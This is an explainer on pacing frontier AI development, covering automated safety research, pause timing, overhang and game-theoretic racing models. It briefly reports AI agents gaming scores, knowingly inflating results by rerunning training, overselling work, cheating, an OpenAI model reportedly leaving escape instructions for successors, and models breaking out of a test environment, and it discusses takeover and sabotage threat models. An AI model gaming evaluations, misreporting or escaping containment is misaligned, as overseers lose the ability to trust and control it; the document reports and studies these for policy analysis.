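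Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions without such a score, each the central question of an unpublished paper. One question, about how to control the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment, while the other was about detecting when data has changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

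The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. More time alone helped these agents very little, since neither paper became good enough to accept after a 24-hour extension. When one experiment was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in much the same ways.

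In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI researchers Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that had probably seen the published technique in training did better, but still fell short of it.

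These are tests of AI research in general, on three questions, and developers have already released stronger models. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Still, the results fit a pattern in which agents do very well when a computer can score each attempt, and much worse when someone has to judge whether an idea is good. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists this weakness as one reason AI progress as a whole might not speed up. Anthropic thinks alignment more often involves problems that are hard to score, so the weakness could slow safety research more than capability research.

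Checking the research may then become the slow step. In Anthropic's experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught this and disqualified the entry. In Epoch's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully. If so, safety knowledge grows only as fast as people can check the agents' ideas, even when a thousand agents produce them a thousand times faster.

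AI might also take over some of the checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers working for the agents found many of the same flaws as the human experts, and they never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds of review. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have made the same decisions.

### Is misbehaviour becoming rarer?

If safety research is productive, one might expect each generation of models to behave better than the last. The evidence from 2026 cannot show whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common, because it comes from different models doing different tasks. In June, OpenAI wrote in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented results and found no significant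 cases. Their agents gave up attractive claims when experiments failed to support them. Epoch's agents, which were trying to raise a score, oversold their work.

Even a good data series would be hard to translate into risk. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and does a million tasks a month. Its successor misbehaves at half that rate but does ten million tasks a month. The number of incidents rises from 1,000 to 5,000 a month, and each may be more serious, because a more capable model can do more damage. Fist and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment, which would count as one incident, the same as a faked test result.

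Safety research can also succeed while the danger grows. In Gan's full-speed scenario, research makes the final model almost five times safer than it would otherwise be, but the hazard still rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 because greater capability raises the underlying danger more than a thousandfold. Models could therefore behave worse over time even if safety research is productive. Good behaviour by models too weak to do much harm would not prove that the research works.

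### Would more of the same research be enough?

Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slower development could allow an extra year or two for safety work, and that today's models make this work far more productive than it was a few years ago. Researchers now have capable systems to study and cheap AI labour to help them. Anthropic adds that running many experiments might make up for AI agents' poor judgment about which ones are worth running. Gan treats Amodei's argument as grounds for optimism, but says a regulator could not rely on it for a numerical estimate.

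Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect extra time to buy much less safety. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers understand too little about their models to choose the models' goals. Researchers can correct their mistakes on weak models, but their methods have to work the first time on a model strong enough to take control, because nobody would get a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI can solve the problem, since an AI capable of doing so would already be dangerous unless someone had aligned it. They want an international halt, and do not think a year or two of extra research would be enough.

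Much of this argument is about whether lessons carry over to later models. Researchers can partly test this by developing a method on one generation of models and checking whether it works on the next, while both are still too weak to take control. A long record of success would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Anthropic ran a small test of this kind when it tried to apply its agents' method to Claude Sonnet 4, and the method did not carry over. The pessimists could answer that even a perfect record would not cover the most important step, from a model that cannot take control to one that can.

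The argument about AI researchers is weaker if alignment research does not require a superintelligence. Many copies of a system about as capable as a good human researcher could do a great deal, and people might be able to control them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes automated alignment research central to the case for hope because human researchers are "too scarce and slow", but argues that the AI researchers would still need time. On this view, automation is a reason to want a slowdown, because more research would get done in each extra month.

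Carlsmith thinks serious work on alignment is worth doing even if alignment is difficult, especially work on making automated alignment researchers safe. Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should more or less give up technical safety work and campaign only for restraint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces opinions of Anthropic to the same disagreement. People who think the problems are hard but solvable with Anthropic's approach view the company favorably, while those who think the problems are much harder see a grim outlook for every developer.

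The amount of time needed is very different under the two sides' views. If safety research is only a fifth as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the 5% monthly limit would take more than seven years, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If nothing learned from the present approach applies to the strongest models, spending more time on that approach only adds state risk. A long halt could still help if people used it to find a different approach, but Gan's model can't be used to estimate how long that would take.

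## At what stage is a slowdown worth most?

Suppose governments could delay the takeoff by one year in total. The delay could come when models have only just automated coding, or when they are close to outperforming top experts at everything. A later delay would let researchers study a nearly finished system at the stage where most of the danger lies. With an earlier delay, the year itself would be less dangerous, and researchers could use what they learned to make every later step safer.

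### Why researchers might learn most at the end

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for slowing down late. It divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has built the decisive system, so safety researchers work on theory and on weaker models without knowing which of their methods will fit the final design. In Phase 2, developers have the system but hold back from deploying it widely.

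Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can run the real system in a closed environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the safety work. The gains shrink as they solve the easier problems. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, close to the Phase 1 rate for several years, and then very slow.

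To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that launching on the first day of Phase 2 would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe. Research removes 80% of the remaining risk a year for four months, 40% a year for the next twelve months, and 10% a year after that. The risk falls to 23% after four months and 14% after sixteen, but another year lowers it only to about 13%. Bostrom weighs this progress against the people who die of ordinary causes during the wait, about 2.5% a year in the simplest version of the model. With these numbers, the best pause lasts sixteen months.

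Bostrom finds that the best pause is often a few months or a few years, across a wide range of starting risks. It can also be worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the more productive research sooner, and then slowing down.

The length of a late pause can also be adjusted in response to evidence. In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals its actual risk. Under the best policy, the system usually launches within a year or two if it started out fairly safe, and later if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very risky system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

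All of this assumes that developers can study the finished system safely. Bostrom acknowledges that near-final AI could make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. But in the model, the AI itself can cause a catastrophe only after developers launch it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, so a system can cause trouble before its launch.

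### The case for starting early

Pausing is far less dangerous with a weak model than with a strong one. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard rises from 0.00235 a month at the start of the takeoff to about 0.60 a month at the end, even after all the safety research done along the way. A one-month pause at the end is therefore about as dangerous as a 250-month pause at the start.

A late pause also cannot undo earlier harm. If a model escapes or a rival steals it in the tenth month, a pause in the fifteenth won't bring it back. The AI Futures Project points out that rivals can copy a frontier model by stealing it or by distillation, which is training their own model on its outputs. An early slowdown keeps the frontier lower for longer, so rivals have less to copy and companies have more time to improve their security. Slowing early would normally shrink a country's lead, but if security is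 improving quickly, it could leave the country further ahead at the capability levels that matter most.

Starting early also has political advantages. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait might change its mind, or might recognise the agreed threshold only after developers had passed a more dangerous one. Slowing down early would also set a precedent and give auditors practice. Bostrom worries instead that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

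The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think aggressive pacing would be clearly good today and others think it would be neutral or slightly good, but all of them want to try a moderate version immediately.

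### Putting a value on each month

Gan compares the two sides with a formula for a short pause:

Hazard saved per month = (rate of learning × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of the takeoff, the value of a pause is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development continues, less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce and standing still becomes more dangerous, so the value falls to zero at month 15.9 of an 18-month takeoff. If the developer moves its capability research chips to safety during the pause, it learns 2.2 times as fast, and a short pause lowers risk until month 16.7.

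Slowing down before the last three months gives people more time to gain knowledge that also reduces the hazard during them, without adding time at the most dangerous levels. This is a reason to slow down earlier, even though three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in those three months.

This result depends on how useful early research is. The table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which the developer switches its research chips to safety work. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

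| Research productivity at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at once | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. Even then, it lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the best time to start the pause under these conditions is month 26, and the advantage grows to about six points.

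Bostrom's windfall could be larger than a threefold rise in productivity. By Gan's formula, a short pause one month before the end lowers risk only if research at that point removes more than about 24% of the remaining hazard each month. In the first stretch of the invented example above, research removes 80% a year, or about 13% a month. A windfall of that size would not be enough if keeping the near-final system running were as dangerous as Gan assumes.

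Gan's main scenario also excludes any danger after the takeoff ends, on the grounds that a top-level AI still under control could help align its successors. If the danger continues, a late slowdown is worth much more, because knowledge gained at the end protects everyone afterwards. The best time to slow down therefore depends heavily on whether most of the danger comes from building and testing the final system or from living with it afterwards.

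### Learn first, then replay

A government might promise to keep the hazard below about 5% in every month and to limit the takeoff to 30 months. As the previous section explained, keeping the hazard that low requires at least 17 months of safety research using all of a developer's computing power.

The developer can't avoid this minimum by pausing or by changing the order of the work. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer can't keep both promises under any policy. Meeting the minimum isn't enough, because a developer that uses all its computing power for safety never builds the next model.

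Gan therefore looks for a policy that leaves enough computing power for both. In "learn, then replay", the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but a year later.

The second part takes a smaller share of the developer's computing power because the total has grown. Suppose the developer starts with 100 units of computing power and would normally use 50 for capability research. If its total doubles every six months, it has 400 units after a year. It still needs only 50 to begin the original path, which leaves 350 for safety. Capability research takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and this share stays the same throughout the replay because the total and the amount needed for capability research grow at the same rate.

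This policy stays within the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the productivity Gan assumes, the policy's chance of catastrophe is 2%. Between 57% and 69%, Gan finds no policy that works but doesn't rule one out.

The drawback is that customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates the loss at only 13% of the value of five years of service, because customers get a much larger computing supply afterwards. The calculation assumes that this supply keeps doubling every six months throughout, which is unlikely for companies with no customers unless a government or very patient investors paid for the chips.

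A version that loses less service lasts 7.5 months before the replay begins, then gives 21% of computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. It loses 4.1% of five years' service and leaves an 8% risk, but it stays within the ceiling only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

The 8% and 2% figures also depend on the assumption that everything researchers learn from the first model still protects against the last. If only half of that knowledge carries over, even the version with no customers requires safety research to be about 7% more productive than Gan assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less to carry over, so these figures do not answer their objection.

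### Pauses, fixed shares, lags and ceilings

The AI Futures Project lists several ways a government could pace frontier AI development: pause it, fix how companies divide their computing power, require them to do AI research with older models, or cap the risk they run. Gan compares these rules after adjusting each one to delay the frontier by up to a year. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from a 75% chance of catastrophe, so negative numbers mean less risk.

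| Rule | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | A quarter as productive | No safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | −55 | −21 | −5 |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | −12 | −6 | −4 |
| Fixed shares of computing power | −59 | −15 | +5 |
| Lag on models used for AI research | −7 | +12 | +17 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | −11 | +24 | Takeoff cannot finish |

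The two pauses differ so much because only the first uses the freed chips for safety work. Fixed shares of computing power do slightly better when research is productive, because safety gets about 25% throughout the takeoff, while capability research gets about 8%. They do worse than a pause when research achieves nothing, because they lengthen every stage, including the dangerous ones, whereas early pauses add time only while the hazard is low.

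The ceiling does surprisingly badly, with a 64.5% chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulation. The simulated developer runs at full speed until it reaches the limit in month 13, then slows down just enough to stay there until month 30. About 17 months at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month add 0.83 to the cumulative hazard, and the earlier months add another 0.20. Learning first and then replaying stays within the same ceiling with the same delay, but leaves a 2% risk. Because the ceiling limits only the hazard in each month, the total depends on how well the developer prepares before reaching it.

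This problem gets worse if research is less productive than expected. If a regulator keeps the original ceiling, the simulated developer needs 25 extra months instead of 12 when research is half as productive as expected, and 52 when it is a quarter as productive. By contrast, a fixed share or a lag keeps the dates roughly predictable but leaves the danger uncertain.

The AI Futures Project still considers a well-run risk ceiling the best option, because companies could also meet it with the safety measures described earlier. The group dislikes fixed shares because they add most of their time at low capability levels, and it would rather have that time later. The early time is an advantage in Gan's calculation, which treats early research as fully useful later.

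Gan's comparison probably undervalues making companies wait before they use new models for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring a lag of at least nine months after a model finishes training, which would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor. Gan's model omits this benefit because its hazard depends on the strongest model in existence, regardless of which model does the research.

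### Does a pause store up a dangerous jump?

Learning first works because computing power piles up during the pause. Critics of pausing fear this same buildup, known as an overhang. If developers can use all the accumulated chips for capability research as soon as the pause ends, they may race through the most dangerous capability levels.

In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for a year at the start resumes with four times as many research chips and initially works twice as fast. The takeoff then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the year-long pause delays its end by only 5.2 months.

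Rapid progress after a pause may leave researchers with less time at the stages where they would learn most. *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's likely course, describes rapid progress near dangerous capability levels as especially harmful for this reason. Bostrom adds that society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, a ban could last until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

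A fast catch-up can still lower the total risk if taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. But if the danger of a step grows in proportion to speed (the case ζ = 2 above), a year-long pause in which nobody learns anything raises the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario by about three percentage points, instead of lowering it by five. Safety research that removed a little over 1% of the remaining hazard each month would cancel that rise.

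As AI Impacts explains, a jump also requires that developers can catch up with where they would have been and that the restriction ends suddenly or fails, but neither is certain.

Catching up after a pause may be hard because developers learn by building. A training run with 10^28 calculations would probably go better for a company that had completed one with 10^27 a year earlier. A pause could also drive away investors and researchers, so fewer new ideas would accumulate. Chip production might slow too, since AI is a major market for the chips it uses. A reader of AI Impacts objected that computing power may be the main limit on AI progress and will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection applies more strongly to policies that let companies keep serving customers, because those companies would keep buying chips and paying staff.

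There are few historical examples of such a jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by a rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before progress stopped again, just short of the old trend.

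Other possible examples of overhang were weaker. Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up, but a technical problem within the field caused the stall. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that stored-up improvements had made alcohol much cheaper. The discussion *are there examples of overhang for other technologies* mentions the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, but no other great power's navy followed the same pattern.

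A technology can spread faster when the things it needs are already in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the World Wide Web's rapid spread to the many people who already had computers and modems. But no ban had held the web back, and the jump was in use rather than capability.

AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would probably resume at its old rate or a slower one, partly because governments rarely lift restrictions completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and researchers never regained their original freedom. But because complete reversals are rare, few cases show what happens after one, so the survey of past cases is only weak evidence about a ban on AI that ended suddenly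 and completely.

A national AI pause might well end with all its limits lifted at once, because a government that paused only for as long as its lead allowed would have reason to do this when a rival approached. International agreements could last longer and leave more chips unused. The AI Futures Project fears a very fast takeoff if such an agreement collapsed, so its international plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

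When a pause ends by choice, regulators can require a gradual restart. AI Impacts suggests a limit on training runs that rises over time, or safety tests for each large run, instead of a fixed limit that is lifted all at once. Gan's replay is also a gradual restart, since the developer returns to its original pace and spends the accumulated computing power on safety. Auditors would have to enforce that split between safety and other development for the 18 months after the pause, when the developer could move faster by reassigning the safety chips.

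## Why might competition push developers to go too fast?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a single developer or government chooses one speed for everyone. In reality, several companies choose separately, and each would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have modeled when this leads companies to go faster than they themselves would like.

### Cutting safety to finish first

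*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The risk therefore depends only on the winner's caution, however careful the other teams were.

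A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because it only matters who won if the AI works. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where the team wins, or ε/n overall. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

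Safety level = μ / (e × n)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose μ, which measures how much skill matters relative to cutting safety, and e, which measures the stakes, are both 1. Two teams then settle on a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, which means an 80% chance. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the risk it would take as the winner. But cutting safety improves its chances as much as before. Lower stakes reduce the danger. If e is 0.5, two teams take no risks, and five face a 60% chance of disaster. A larger μ also helps, because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

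### Why better information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the chance of disaster when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
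| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, since doing so adds risk only if it wins. When every team has full information, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 1. The runner-up can win only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's level is above 0.2, the runner-up can go that low and still have some chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, which makes the chance of disaster 80%.

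More information and more teams don't always raise the risk. If skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. If skill matters a lot, more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak.

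The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other, and the model does not represent how long development takes. It shows why competition could make the winning AI less safe, but not how quickly companies would develop that AI or whether they could agree to slow down.

### A safety threshold that rises over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment and react to each other. Speeds range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, and could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

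Each unit of progress a company makes raises its profits by a proportion α (alpha), and each unit its rival makes lowers them by β (beta). Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits rise by α − β when each advances by one unit.

Suppose both start at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ (lambda) a year. If they pace themselves to stay exactly at the threshold, their profits grow at g × (α − β) a year and there is no danger. If they race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the companies may lose everything. With future profits discounted at a rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit makes the two futures worth

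Pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when the number under its fraction line is smaller, which means

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and joint progress at full speed adds 20% a year to profits, they give up 10% a year, so they do better by pacing together if the hazard is above 10% a year.

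That cut-off is very high. A hazard of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within a decade, and the two companies would still earn more by racing, because each counts only its own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also counted some of the losses to society.

Faster safety progress lowers the cut-off, because companies then give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-off falls to 4% a year.

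### Why a shared preference for pacing may not be enough

The cut-off shows which future the companies would choose if they had to choose together. But each chooses separately, so pacing also has to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing only its own behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities, depending on both α and α − β. The table again uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

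| Hazard above the threshold | Condition | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% a year | λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 10% to 25% a year | λ between the two cut-offs | Racing and pacing |
| More than 25% a year | λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The upper cut-off is higher because a company loses more by slowing down alone. A company that gives up one unit of capability loses α if its rival races, but only α − β if its rival slows down too. In return, slowing down alone keeps the frontier below the threshold for at most an extra 1/(1 − g) years, which removes up to λ/(1 − g) of hazard. This is worth doing only if λ is above (1 − g)α. If the rival is level or ahead, slowing down alone removes no hazard, because the rival then sets the frontier.

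Between 10% and 25%, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. They can keep pacing if each expects the other to respond to any violation by racing forever. If each expects the other to race regardless, both race.

The leading company may not hold back even when the hazard is above 25%. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the company would have to wait through a long and dangerous pause for safety to catch up, and it may prefer to keep earning profits while it can. Companies that start pacing early avoid this problem.

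### Secret progress

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice immediately that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. With this lag, a company that breaks an agreement races unopposed until the lag ends, and it keeps its lead even if its rival races afterwards.

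The longest lag an agreement can survive depends on the hazard. With the numbers above and future profits discounted at 30% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about eight months if the hazard is 12% a year, and about 22 months if it is 15%. Below 10%, pacing fails even with a very short lag, and above 25%, it can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag, although verifying an agreement between rivals raises its own problems.

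This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually raises the danger. But in their model, teams can respond to what they learn about each other only by taking more or less risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can punish a rival that speeds up, but only if they can see it speeding up.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between two companies in which a company that stops developing can never restart. The danger comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from continuing, the race always ends at or before a certain point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If companies learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops,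 and disaster is then certain.

Suppose each company suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop. If news that a company has stopped travels faster, stopping first is safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it is also less risky to keep racing until the rival has proved that it will stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the model's unit of time is a year and news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the companies can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each would rather wait for proof, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Stopping first can be the better choice only if the lag is below 7 months. Companies with so little trust in each other can stop only because the illustration assumes an extreme hazard,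 equal to a 63% chance of disaster in a single year.

### Can more danger make companies race harder?

In both models, a higher hazard generally makes companies more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh describe an exception, in which the danger remains after both companies have stopped. A company then stops only when

Profit growth from continuing ≤ yearly rise in the hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

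Suppose the discount rate is 5%, and continuing for a year raises the hazard by two percentage points and profits by 10%. If the hazard is already 5%, the right-hand side is 20%, which is more than the 10% gain in profits, so the company stops. If the hazard is already 20%, the right-hand side is 8%, which is less than the gain, so the company continues. Its expected future is already so short that it loses little from a bit more danger.

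This is a state risk, like the hazard in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but in that paper a pause gives safety work time to catch up. Companies have much less reason to pause if the danger stays the same while they wait. People who disagree about how much extra time improves safety therefore also disagree about how companies will behave.

The size of the catastrophe may not deter companies either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, if there are enough competitors, companies keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the company that gets there.

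Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 200, whoever builds it. If it goes well, the company that built it gains 100 and the others gain nothing. The builder can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a company that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −80, so if someone is going to build AGI anyway, each company would rather be the one that does.

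If the harm from the catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, winning would still be worth 60 more than losing. The winner and the losers suffer the same harm, so it cancels out when the two outcomes are compared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in a model of when to deploy AGI, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing. This result depends on companies being unable to affect how likely the catastrophe is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a leader can lower the risk by slowing down, so the harm no longer cancels out.

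Shared danger may have restrained rivals before. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that biological weapons have rarely been used, despite a weak treaty against them, because they are likely to infect whoever uses them. But a leader who releases a dangerous germ can expect harm within weeks, while an AI company might earn large profits for years before anything goes wrong.

### How much speed comes from competition?

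*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds three competing companies to the takeoff model used in earlier sections. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same share for all three companies to maximise their combined payoff.

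| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The difference comes from how much hazard a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under a rule that applies to all three companies, waiting only delays profits, so a month is worth it if it removes 0.25% of the total hazard defined earlier. A company choosing alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the rest of the loss falls on its two rivals. This triples the threshold to 0.75%. The risk of losing the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, so a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it removes about 8.3%.

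The 18 months is an assumption, not a result, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would go at that speed. In the fitted model, a company with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Nobody has measured whether a lead is worth that much. The contest also explains less if AI is safer. It accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 44% when it carries a 25% chance. (These are averages, because the answer depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the shared hazard first.)

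The 69-month figure is even less realistic. Under the best common rule, companies use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. They finish only because their computing power doubles every six months and is about 2,900 times larger by the end.

The comparison is more useful for showing which policies leave companies with an incentive to race. In the model, if every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing companies raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while the same safety share under a common rule would lower it to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit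 on speed, so in the model they keep racing.

One company's restraint also reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to every company. If one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Gan also finds that companies would slow down to the pace a common rule would set if each published all its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help a company win. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

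### Would fewer companies be safer?

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two companies race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. This agrees with most of the results from Armstrong and colleagues and suggests that mergers could reduce the danger.

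*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds the opposite, that the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors and additional ones make the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can be an equilibrium. The case for fewer companies is therefore weaker than it appears from the first three models, since it depends on details such as whether a new company brings its own chips or takes a share of a fixed supply. Going from two companies to one would end the race in all of these models, but going from five to four might not help.

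The effect of limiting resources is also uncertain. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. More resources raise the risk when there are many companies, but can lower it when there are few, because each then has enough to work on safety as well. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

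### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

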